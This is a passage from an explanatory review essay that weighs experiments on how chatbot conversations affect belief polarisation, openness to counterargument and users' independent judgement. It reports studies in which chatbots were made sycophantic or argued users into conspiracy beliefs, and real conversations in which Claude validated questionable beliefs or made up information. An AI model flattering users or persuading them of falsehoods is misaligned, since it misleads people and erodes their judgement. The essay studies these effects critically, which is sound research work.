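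People's views converged in the polls, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They diverged after the chatbot conversations, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about AI. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it practically unchanged.

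Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot contradicts people less than a political opponent does. This is possible, but the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), and nobody measured how sycophantic the conversations were. The safer conclusion is that a chatbot can give people many of the considerations they would meet in a deliberative poll without bringing their views closer together. That convergence may depend on having other citizens in the room.

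### Reconciling the results

The experiments disagree much less once one sets out what each chatbot did and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Default | Random examples | More confident, less likely to find the rule |
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to agree | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
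| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving | Disapproving replies | More convinced of being in the right |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitation of consumer products | No chat | Opposite-leaning people closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructed to be more sycophantic | No chat | No detectable change in the gap |
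| Hewitt and colleagues | Discussion partner, not told to persuade | Chat about travel | Views perhaps slightly more spread out |

Whenever researchers compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic or critical one, the more sycophantic one left people closer to their original view or more extreme in the same direction. Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all found this. It is still unclear whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people more entrenched than no chatbot would, and there is little evidence that it does. Two of the three studies that tested this found either no significant effect or a helpful one, and the third found a small effect that may be due to chance. The number puzzle doesn't settle the question, because its best result came from a chatbot that gave people random samples of the truth, and hardly anyone has access to such a chatbot.

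The subject matter probably makes a difference too. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence in objective and subjective tasks, and in moral and non-moral ones, which is evidence against the view that chatbots help with facts and do harm with values. But in all their tasks, participants had first met the problem a few minutes earlier, and the chatbot had access to all of it. People arrive at a conversation about abortion with views they have defended for years. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side, so it can't supply what the other person would have said. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

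A chatbot's influence also seems to depend more on which facts it gives than on how warmly it agrees. In the political experiments, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but validation alone did not. In the decision tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. The man with the statin can easily notice and discount a chatbot's praise for his question, but it is much harder for him to notice that the chatbot has left out a trial he has never heard of.

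## Are people harder to persuade after a private conversation with a chatbot?

The man's friend knows about the trial that the chatbot left out and can tell him about it the next evening. But his conversation with the chatbot may have changed how he responds. The hypothesis is that people who have discussed a question privately with a chatbot respond less to a good argument from someone else than they otherwise would. The experiments so far do not fully test this, but several come close enough to be informative.

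### Why a chatbot might make people resistant

Stating a view can commit a person to it. The man may have typed that the drug isn't worth the muscle pain, and he may then want to stay consistent with that. The experiment by Li and colleagues, in which Americans prepared for a group discussion of a policy, offers slight support for this. Some participants talked to a chatbot, some watched a video, and others spent seven minutes writing alone about their view, what they knew, and how an opponent might argue. The writers' positions ended up more extreme than the video watchers', by 0.14 standard deviations. This difference was only just significant, in one of many exploratory comparisons, and it disappeared after the group discussion. People who discussed the same questions with the chatbot showed no significant change of this kind. A commitment made only to a chatbot may also be weak, because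 the man can drop it without losing face.

He may also come away with *rehearsed rebuttals*. If the chatbot told him that many people who ache on a statin would have ached anyway, he can repeat this to his friend. That makes him better at replying, and he can still listen. But if he spends the conversation waiting to use his reply, he may not notice that the friend's trial is about something else.

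Another possible mechanism is *inoculation*, which the psychologist William McGuire developed as an idea in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that people who meet weakened counterarguments become more resistant to later persuasion, much as a vaccine protects against infection. A 2010 meta-analysis found that the protection extends even to counterarguments that were not part of the treatment. Chatbots often add a short paragraph on objections, with a reply to each. If that paragraph contains a weak version of the friend's argument, the man may think he has already dealt with the real one. But inoculation researchers write their messages to create resistance, and a chatbot's paragraph may be too brief, or too fair to the other side, to have the same effect.

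Finally, the man may feel that a better source than his friend has already settled the matter. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative while seeing an AI's verdict. Some also saw a second opinion from another person, which made them less likely to follow the AI. This suggests that the AI's verdict had not settled the matter. Their accuracy did not significantly change, because they followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right. The results were similar when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI.

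The participants listened to their peers, then, but without distinguishing good objections from bad ones. The man's situation differs in two ways. He hears his friend's opinion a day after the chatbot's, while the participants saw both opinions at once. He may also reasonably think that the chatbot knows more about statins than his friend does, but judging whether a film review is positive takes no expertise. As the cases of the man and his neighbour showed, someone with good reason to think that a source has already considered an argument may be right not to change their view. Experimenters who find that chatbot users change their views less must therefore also ask how much change was justified.

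### Less movement in a group discussion

Li and colleagues found that people who had first talked to a questioning chatbot changed their views by 0.15 points less during the group discussion than people who had watched a video. But the chatbot users had changed their views by 0.18 points more before the discussion, so the total change was about the same in both groups.

Chatbot users can shift less during a discussion without being more resistant to argument. Suppose the arguments on both sides justify a rating of 4, and three people start at 6. Ann uses no chatbot and moves to 4 during the discussion. Ben moves to 5 with the chatbot and then to 4 in the discussion. Carl stays at 6 with the chatbot and moves to 5 in the discussion. Ben and Carl both move one point in the discussion, but only Carl has resisted good arguments. People with and without the chatbot shifted equally in total, which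 suggests that most chatbot users were more like Ben.

Other results fit this reading. The chatbot users were not significantly more certain of their views when they entered the discussion, and they reported a better understanding of why people disagreed with them. The distance between the two most extreme members of a group also shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups and by 0.37 in the video groups, though that difference may be due to chance. People who move less can still converge as much or more, because movement does not always bring people together. If three people at 2, 4 and 6 all move up a point, they are as far apart as before. If only the outer two move, by half a point each towards the middle, the average movement is a third of a point and the distance between them shrinks by one.

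An AI judge scored the chatbot groups' discussions 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups', so about 62% of them beat the median video group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. If people in those groups heard better arguments, one might expect their opinions to have shifted more. They may have already considered many of those arguments with the chatbot, as Ben had, but the averages alone can't prove this. The evidence would be stronger if the people whose opinions shifted most before the discussion shifted least during it.

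The quality scores may also be biased, because the judge was the same model as the chatbot and may have given higher scores to messages that resembled its own. Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, and their totals agreed fairly well with the judge's (a correlation of 0.70), but the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias.

A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues grouped people only with others who had prepared the same way, so chatbot users argued only with other chatbot users. The experiment therefore shows what happens when everyone prepares this way, and cannot separate a change in how people listen from a change in how they argue. The neutral chatbot also could not look anything up, whereas a default chatbot would have answered questions and might have taken the user's side.

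### Opinions that changed before the opponent spoke

The experiment by Song and colleagues seems to offer a more direct test, because its 83 participants talked to a chatbot and then to a human opponent. But according to the method and results sections, the researchers measured opinion change by comparing what people said before the chatbot conversation with what they said immediately after it, before the opponent had spoken. After a chatbot that always opposed them, 59% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 31% after a balanced chatbot and 33% after one that always agreed. These figures measure how many people changed their opinion during the chatbot conversation, not how open they were to persuasion afterwards. Song and colleagues nonetheless present the result as greater openness in the abstract, and write in the discussion that people changed their stance during the later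 conversation with a person.

The figure is uncertain even as a measure of the chatbot's influence. A third of the people whose chatbot only agreed with them also counted as having changed their opinion, which is hard to explain as persuasion. Participants answered in their own words, and a move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, so some changes in every group may reflect looser wording. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was not significant according to the text, but was significant according to a summary table. The counts (16 of 27 people against 9 of 27) give a p-value of about 0.06.

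The conversation with the opponent could not show who was harder to persuade either. The opponent was a research assistant who followed a script, disagreeing with whatever view the participant expressed and then gradually moving towards a consensus. The conversation ended only when the two agreed, so no participant could finish it still disagreeing. The groups also faced different arguments. For example, participants whom the opposing chatbot had just persuaded to switch sides then heard arguments for their original view.

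Song and colleagues did measure how people talked in this conversation. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot voiced agreement with their opponent in 49% of their turns, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in every group. This counts a little against the hypothesis, since one might have expected people whose chatbot had backed them throughout to agree less with an opponent. But people can say "You make a good point" without being persuaded, and Song and colleagues suggest that they had picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance implies, because the test treated each turn as independent although each person contributed about six.

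Practice with an opposing chatbot may also lead people to judge a speaker by their arguments. Among participants who liked their opponent, those who had faced the opposing chatbot mostly praised the opponent's reasoning, while the others more often mentioned friendliness. Judging by arguments could make people more open in the full sense, more willing to yield to strong arguments but not to weak ones. The experiment could not test this because it did not vary the strength of the opponent's arguments. It also used only one topic, whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

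### Reactions to a new opposing article

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from an older experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), in which 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as whether cities that shelter undocumented immigrants should get federal money. Some used an ordinary web search. The others used one of two conversational systems built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both were instructed to stay neutral, and one cited its sources. All three systems drew on the same articles. Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5.

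People who had used web search agreed with the supporting article 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. The gap was 1.79 points for people who had used a conversational system, or 1.89 if the system cited sources. As the hypothesis predicts, people's own attitudes had hardly changed in any group, but those who had used a conversational system reacted differently to what they read next.

There are other explanations, though. The gap would also widen if people simply liked the supporting article more, and nobody measured whether the opposing article changed anyone's mind. The web searchers in the comparison group had also clicked on more than three opposing articles each, on average, which may have made them more receptive to another one. Without a group who did no searching, there is no way to tell whether the AI made people less receptive or had no effect while the web search made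 them more receptive.

People in the study also asked more questions that leaned towards their own view when they searched with the conversational systems. One participant called American colleges overpriced and greedy before asking about forgiving student debt. Someone who argues a case while asking a question may be rehearsing that case, even if the answer is balanced.

A second experiment compared the neutral systems with versions that leaned towards or against the user's view. The gap between the two articles was 2.44 points after the agreeing version, 1.84 after the neutral one and 1.51 after the opposing one. Only the agreeing version differed significantly from the neutral one, so agreement seems to have made people less receptive to the other side, while opposition had no detectable effect. The agreeing version had also pushed people's attitudes slightly further in their original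 direction, which may explain part of the wider gap.

### Arguing one's own side with an AI

If commitment and rehearsal make people harder to persuade, arguing at length for their own view should too. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about a political issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, which played an outspoken acquaintance at a party and took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Some participants had to defend their real opinion and others had to argue against it. Two weeks later, 350 participants returned to do the same kind of task on a different issue.

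People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved towards the other side, by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who defended their view in an essay. Whether the chatbot debated to win or looked for common ground made no significant difference. Zhu and colleagues had expected a debate to entrench these participants, as it sometimes does with students who argue their own side in class.

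So rehearsing a case doesn't harden people's views if the chatbot keeps arguing back. A default chatbot might not, especially if the user asks for help with their own side. The people told to argue *against* their real opinion give some idea of what could happen then, because their chatbot defended what they believed. Right after the conversation, their reported understanding of the other side's perspective was 0.53 standard deviations lower than that of people who had written the same kind of essay alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable chatbot arguing eloquently for people's real opinions discouraged them from reconsidering. This resembles the feeling that a better source has settled the matter. But the comparison is fragile, because few people wrote essays and about 17% of participants in the relevant chatbot groups did not argue against their own view as instructed.

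The second session provides little evidence about whether people became harder to persuade. People who had defended their own side felt less hostile towards their political opponents after the first conversation, but this effect had disappeared by the second session. Their opinions on issues they had not discussed with the chatbot did not change. The second session used a new issue, so it could not show whether people had kept their changed opinion on the first one. No other person argued with them at any point.

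People are usually harder to persuade when they hold an attitude strongly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment with GPT-4 and 1,968 people, and the result in its title suggests that chatbots do not create resistance by strengthening attitudes. That result is in tension with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people became more certain after conversations with an agreeable chatbot.

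### Correcting a belief that a chatbot created

False beliefs that people got entirely from a chatbot are a good test of whether beliefs formed this way are hard to change. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue either for or against it. In the first study, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

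In the correction that followed, the people it had misled read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. A new copy of GPT-4o, given the whole earlier conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second study, with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

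The correction therefore worked very well, and the first chatbot had clearly not made these people impossible to persuade. But it may still have had some lasting effect. People whose chatbot argued against the theory from the beginning ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first study and 12.9 below it in the second. People who were first misled by a chatbot and then corrected ended about 6 points higher than that in the first study and about 10 points higher in the second.

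| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after the chatbot argued for the theory | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start, for people misled and then corrected | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Final belief compared with the start, for people who heard only arguments against | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The misled people look very open to correction when judged by how far their views moved, but slightly resistant when judged by where their views ended up. The comparison is not a fair test of resistance, because the correcting chatbot was told to rebut particular false claims, while the chatbot that argued against the theory from the beginning could use any argument. Some of what the misleading chatbot said was also true, so the correction may not have rebutted those points.

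The correction also doesn't show how people would respond to a friend. It combined undermining evidence (the notice) with rebutting evidence (the second conversation), and people rated their belief only after both. A friend seldom has a transcript of the earlier conversation, let alone the chatbot's secret instructions. The correction came immediately, before people had time to repeat the claims or build on them, and it came from another AI. People's trust in AI had risen by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation, which may have made them more willing to believe the next chatbot but no more willing to believe a person.

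Someone who accepts one chatbot's false claims and then another's corrections within the hour is certainly easy to persuade. This counts as openness only if they would have resisted false corrections from a second chatbot, which the experiment did not test.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combined a default chatbot, a group without one, and a later argument from a person who had not used a chatbot.

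| Study | Chatbot | Comparison without a chatbot | Later challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Neutral questioner | Irrelevant video | People with the same preparation |
| Song and colleagues | Instructed to oppose, agree or balance | None | A person, but after the last opinion measure |
| *Generative Echo Chamber?* | Instructed to be neutral or take a side | Web search | Written articles |
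| Zhu and colleagues | Played an opponent | Essay | None |
| Costello and colleagues | Instructed to persuade | None | Another chatbot |

A decisive test would start with people who have a view on some real question, such as whether they should take a statin. Researchers would randomly assign them to discuss that question with a default chatbot or to talk to the same chatbot about something else. The second group could follow *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues had control participants chat about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs, though the medical system would be too close to the subject of statins. A few days later, someone who doesn't know which group anyone is in would give half of each group a standard argument against their view and talk to the other half about something else.

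Experiments on this question need a control group that hears no counterargument, because a chatbot's influence fades on its own. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Without a control group, researchers might credit the counterargument with a change that would have happened anyway.

Researchers would also have to allow for change that the chatbot had already produced. Suppose the chatbot users are 95% confident that the drug is worth taking, and the others are 70% confident. Both groups then hear an argument that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true. If they respond correctly, the chatbot users drop to about 86% and the others to about 44%. The chatbot users seem much more resistant because they moved 9 points and the others moved 26, but both groups divided their odds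 by three. Researchers should therefore compare the factor by which each group's odds change, not the change in percentage points.

Comparing only people who were equally confident when the argument began would be the wrong way to deal with this, because it would undo the random assignment and could create a difference in openness where the chatbot had caused none. Someone who is still only 70% confident in the drug after a chatbot has made a good case for it may be unusually stubborn or have private reasons for doubt. That need not be true of someone at 70% who never discussed the drug with a chatbot.

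The chatbot may also have already raised the friend's argument, in which case the man should not count it twice. Researchers could check the transcripts for this, or choose an argument the chatbot is unlikely to mention.

A study should give some participants a strong argument and others a weak one, so that it measures openness and not just willingness to change one's mind. Open people would respond much more to the strong argument. People whom the chatbot had made more resistant to persuasion would respond little to either, while people it had made less resistant might be persuaded by both.

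Small changes to the design would help separate the mechanisms. If commitment matters, people who only read the chatbot's answer should be less resistant than people who first typed out their own view. Removing the paragraph on objections would test inoculation. Researchers could also give some participants the same text as an anonymous leaflet, to test whether people think a better source has settled the matter.

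Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the argument lowers belief by 10 points among people who did not discuss the question with a chatbot, and by 7.5 among those who did. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each of the four basic groups, or 8,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Presenting the argument to half of them in ten-minute conversations would take nearly 670 hours. A recorded video would be much cheaper, but participants could not answer it with the rebuttals they had rehearsed with the chatbot.

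## Does long reliance on a chatbot weaken people's own judgement?

Suppose the chatbot told the man that the statin would cut his risk of a heart attack by a quarter, and his friend says it will prevent a heart attack in only one man in a hundred. Both figures are correct if four in a hundred men like him would have a heart attack without the drug and three would have one with it. If he can work this out, he will see that his friend has told him how large the benefit is and has not contradicted the chatbot. If he can't, he will probably think that one of them is wrong, and he can then accept his friend's point, reject it, or ask the chatbot again.

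If a chatbot user accepts or rejects a friend's argument without being able to assess it, he isn't responding to its strength, as openness to counterargument requires. Asking the chatbot again may give him the right answer, but his friend's argument can then persuade him only as far as the chatbot's verdict allows. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes two who got stuck while working with AI and asked it for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. Such accounts show that this cycle occurs, but not how common it is or whether earlier reliance on AI had made the students less able to break out of it.

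### Judgement while the chatbot is available

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for handing part of a task to a tool. Someone who does a sum on a calculator, for example, still decides which sum to do. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

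Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot built on GPT-4o gave the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one.

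Shaw and Nave emphasise that people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. This exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the tempting wrong answer without any help. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, from 46% without the chatbot to 32% when its advice was wrong. Overall, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it, but the difference in confidence was larger, at 77% compared with 65%.

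People who can't assess an argument could also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when a chatbot is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. Across the groups with no money at stake, AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

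Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They could reasonably have expected a chatbot to be right about films, and the newer models the team tried often got all but one of the questions right. The fall in correct answers is more troubling, because some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Under preemption, people should defer in this way, but only to a source that deserves it.

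Neither set of experiments shows that anyone's ability had declined. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right. The team concludes that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. But the small payments restored only a little of that willingness. In the third set of results, they raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI, while people without AI gave that answer 32% of the time even with no money at stake.

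### Judgement after the chatbot is gone

Researchers have to test people without the chatbot to find out whether their ability has suffered. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that did this, with 1,222 people. In one, participants answered five reading-comprehension questions with or without GPT-5, then three more on their own. On the last three, those who had started with GPT-5 got 76% right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for those who had never had it.

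In two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI scored lower than the control group, with 57% against 74% in the first and 71% against 77% in the second. The second result is more trustworthy because the first experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who had copied their answers from the AI.

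Some of the difference on fractions probably comes from missed practice, since the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves. Five reading questions give much less practice, so a drop in effort is a likelier explanation there, especially as nobody earned more for answering correctly. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. The study therefore shows how people work just after losing help, and Liu and colleagues say the effect may not last even a few hours.

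### The four-week study

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer and tested a skill closer to openness, telling real news from fake. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain and analysed the 67 who passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants first judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed each one with a GPT-4o chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

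Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than they had been just before using it. But on the new items at the end of the session, they were 15 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy fell on fake items and stayed about the same on real ones.

Conner-Simons writes in *Your brain on AI*, an MIT Media Lab article about the same study, that by week four participants had become 15% worse at identifying fake news without AI "than they were before". Both tests behind that figure came straight after a chatbot session, so it does not measure a decline from before participants had used the chatbot at all, though many readers will assume it does. The tests at the start of each session fit his wording better. Accuracy on those fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

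If the chatbot had reduced people's skill, they should have done clearly worse at the start of later sessions too. It is at least as likely that they were tired by the end of a 40-minute session, or had got used to help and needed time to readjust. Nobody did the same task for four weeks without a chatbot, so the study can't establish the cause or rule out that participants became bored or that the later items were harder.

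The study gives better evidence that people failed to learn. By the start of week 4, they had discussed eight items with a chatbot that explained how to judge them, and they were no better at judging new ones. Conner-Simons adds that about a quarter of participants felt they had improved. Rani and colleagues say this group got worse while feeling they had improved, but the decline they report is an average for all 67 people. They sorted people into such groups by reading their comments, and the sorting looks unreliable because they quote the same participant's words as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

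### Nearly three years of mathematics homework

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, but did not detectably change among ten-year-olds.

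The researchers then looked at a placement test that some students took under supervision. On randomly assigned questions, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. If 70% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that to about 64%. On unsupervised tests, however, the odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching would not easily explain why the odds moved in opposite directions on supervised and unsupervised tests.

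The records don't show who used a chatbot, and the students tested in 2025 are different people from those tested in 2021. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore have evidence that newer students learn less, but not that anyone lost a skill they once had. The finding has little bearing on a man of 55 who learned percentages at school, but a teenager who pastes every word problem into a chatbot may never learn to see that the two figures about the statin agree.

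Doing mathematics is also different from judging arguments about contested subjects. *Search or Chat?* (2026) scored how critically people reasoned when writing about debated topics. The average score was almost the same for people who had used a chatbot (2.82) as for those who had used a search engine (2.85). This is evidence against a harm specific to chatbots, though a comparison with people who had used neither would be more informative.

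### Handing over judgement in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people do when no researcher has set them a task. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) One model filtered out conversations that were plainly irrelevant, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

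- *Reality distortion potential* is the risk that the user will form false beliefs. It is moderate if the chatbot validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when the user delegates moral judgements. It is moderate if the user regularly asks the chatbot who is right or wrong, and severe if they hand over such judgements systematically.
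- *Action distortion potential* arises when the user delegates decisions or acts that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner. It is severe if they do this in many areas of life.

Of the three severe ratings, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe ratings were much more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health had at least one, compared with under 1% of those on software.

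The severe rates are rough because a few classification errors could change them a lot. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues report that the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and confusing moderate with severe would still count as within one level. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the true rates higher.

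In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had written. One would expect this pattern if people who have come to believe something false usually don't realise it. The ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more careful answer, since they never saw one.

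Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell what a user believed later, for instance after talking to a friend. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, but a user who adopted one without mentioning it would not have been counted. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, perhaps because people rarely announce one. Delegating a judgement to a chatbot is also not evidence that someone has lost the ability to make it. A person who asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to shout at their brother may have asked their sister similar questions for years.

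### Handing over a skill while keeping the ability to judge sources

People have always given up skills when something else could do the work. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need to do now that they have GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. On this view, the man with the statin doesn't need to know how to read clinical trials, any more than Hardwig's layman did, as long as he can still tell a good source from a bad one.

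Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, partly tests this reply. Some participants earned money for each right answer and found out after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got neither payment nor feedback. The table covers the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 88% | 80% |
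| Payment and feedback | 92% | 58% |

When people were paid and given feedback, they rejected about twice as much wrong advice, so they had not lost their judgement. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, even though they could see their mistakes as they went along. The man gets no such feedback on advice about statins.

The results also suggest that judging a source is harder to separate from the skill itself than the reply assumes, because participants needed some skill at puzzles to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Feedback showed participants that the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and they followed slightly more of its right answers and far fewer of its wrong ones. Judging it by its track record alone would have made them warier of all its answers, so at least some of them were probably checking the puzzles themselves. In the first experiment, people who scored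 higher on a short reasoning test were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

The reply is stronger where people can judge a source without the skill they have handed over to it. The man can look up an independent test of his chatbot's medical answers without knowing any cardiology. Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent users of AI were not more easily misled, which also supports the reply, although people who use AI often may differ from others in many ways.

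It works less well when people hand over a skill they use to judge sources. Telling real news from fake is one such skill, so the four-week study would be important if an experiment with a control group confirmed its findings. Basic arithmetic is another. If the man can't compare a quarter with one in a hundred, he has to ask the chatbot whether his friend has just contradicted it.

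## How can a chatbot be useful to rely on and still keep its users open to argument?

The man might not have needed to ask if the chatbot had worded its answer differently, saying that the statin would lower his chance of a heart attack from four in a hundred to three. He would then have recognised his friend's figure of one in a hundred. He would have relied on the chatbot just as much, but he could have followed an argument about its answer. Designers can also pursue both aims by having a chatbot cite sources, challenge the user, ask questions, show several viewpoints or hold back its advice.

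### Giving reasons and sources

If the chatbot gives only a verdict, the friend has nothing to argue with. If it also explains where the figures of four and three come from and links to a page, the friend can open the page and point out that the figures are for men with higher cholesterol. So the chatbot's reasons can help the man when he next talks to his friend, even if he could not have judged them alone.

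Explanations and links help less while a user is alone with the chatbot. In the experiments on reliance, explanations rarely helped people notice wrong answers, and few people opened the links. A separate checking tool may help more. McVerry reports that Liao and Sundar found that people trust chatty chatbots even when the chatbots are badly wrong. According to McVerry, they also tried out a verification website and concluded that such tools can make users more sceptical.

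Scepticism is useful only if most of the answers it leads users to reject are wrong. In the earlier example, where the AI is right in 27 of its 34 disagreements with the user, he must be almost four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice (27 divided by 7) to do better than he would by accepting everything. The same requirement applies to any design that works by making people doubt a reliable chatbot.

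A chatbot could better direct the user's doubt by stating what would change its answer. If it adds that the advice may not hold for someone who has reacted badly to a similar drug, the man knows which objection from his friend to take seriously.

### Challenging the user

*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) compares challenging an idea to peer review and the Socratic method, in which an idea counts as good only after someone has tested it. A challenge can also give the user practice in hearing an objection before a friend raises one.

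Hall and Hart (2026) tested how people respond to this, in an experiment that Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a romantic or relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default form.

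People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. Hall and Hart interpret this as greater *cognitive engagement*, meaning effort to reason about the problem and explain it. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

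People who engage more with a chatbot may not be more open to argument. Someone whose chatbot has just disputed their account of a quarrel has more to reply to, and they may use a long reply to rethink their account carefully or to defend it thoroughly. If they defend it, they may leave with rebuttals ready for the next person who disagrees. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and as Lee notes, they studied one conversation about one kind of problem. The result for the default chatbot is still a bad sign for relationship advice, where the chatbot hears only one side.

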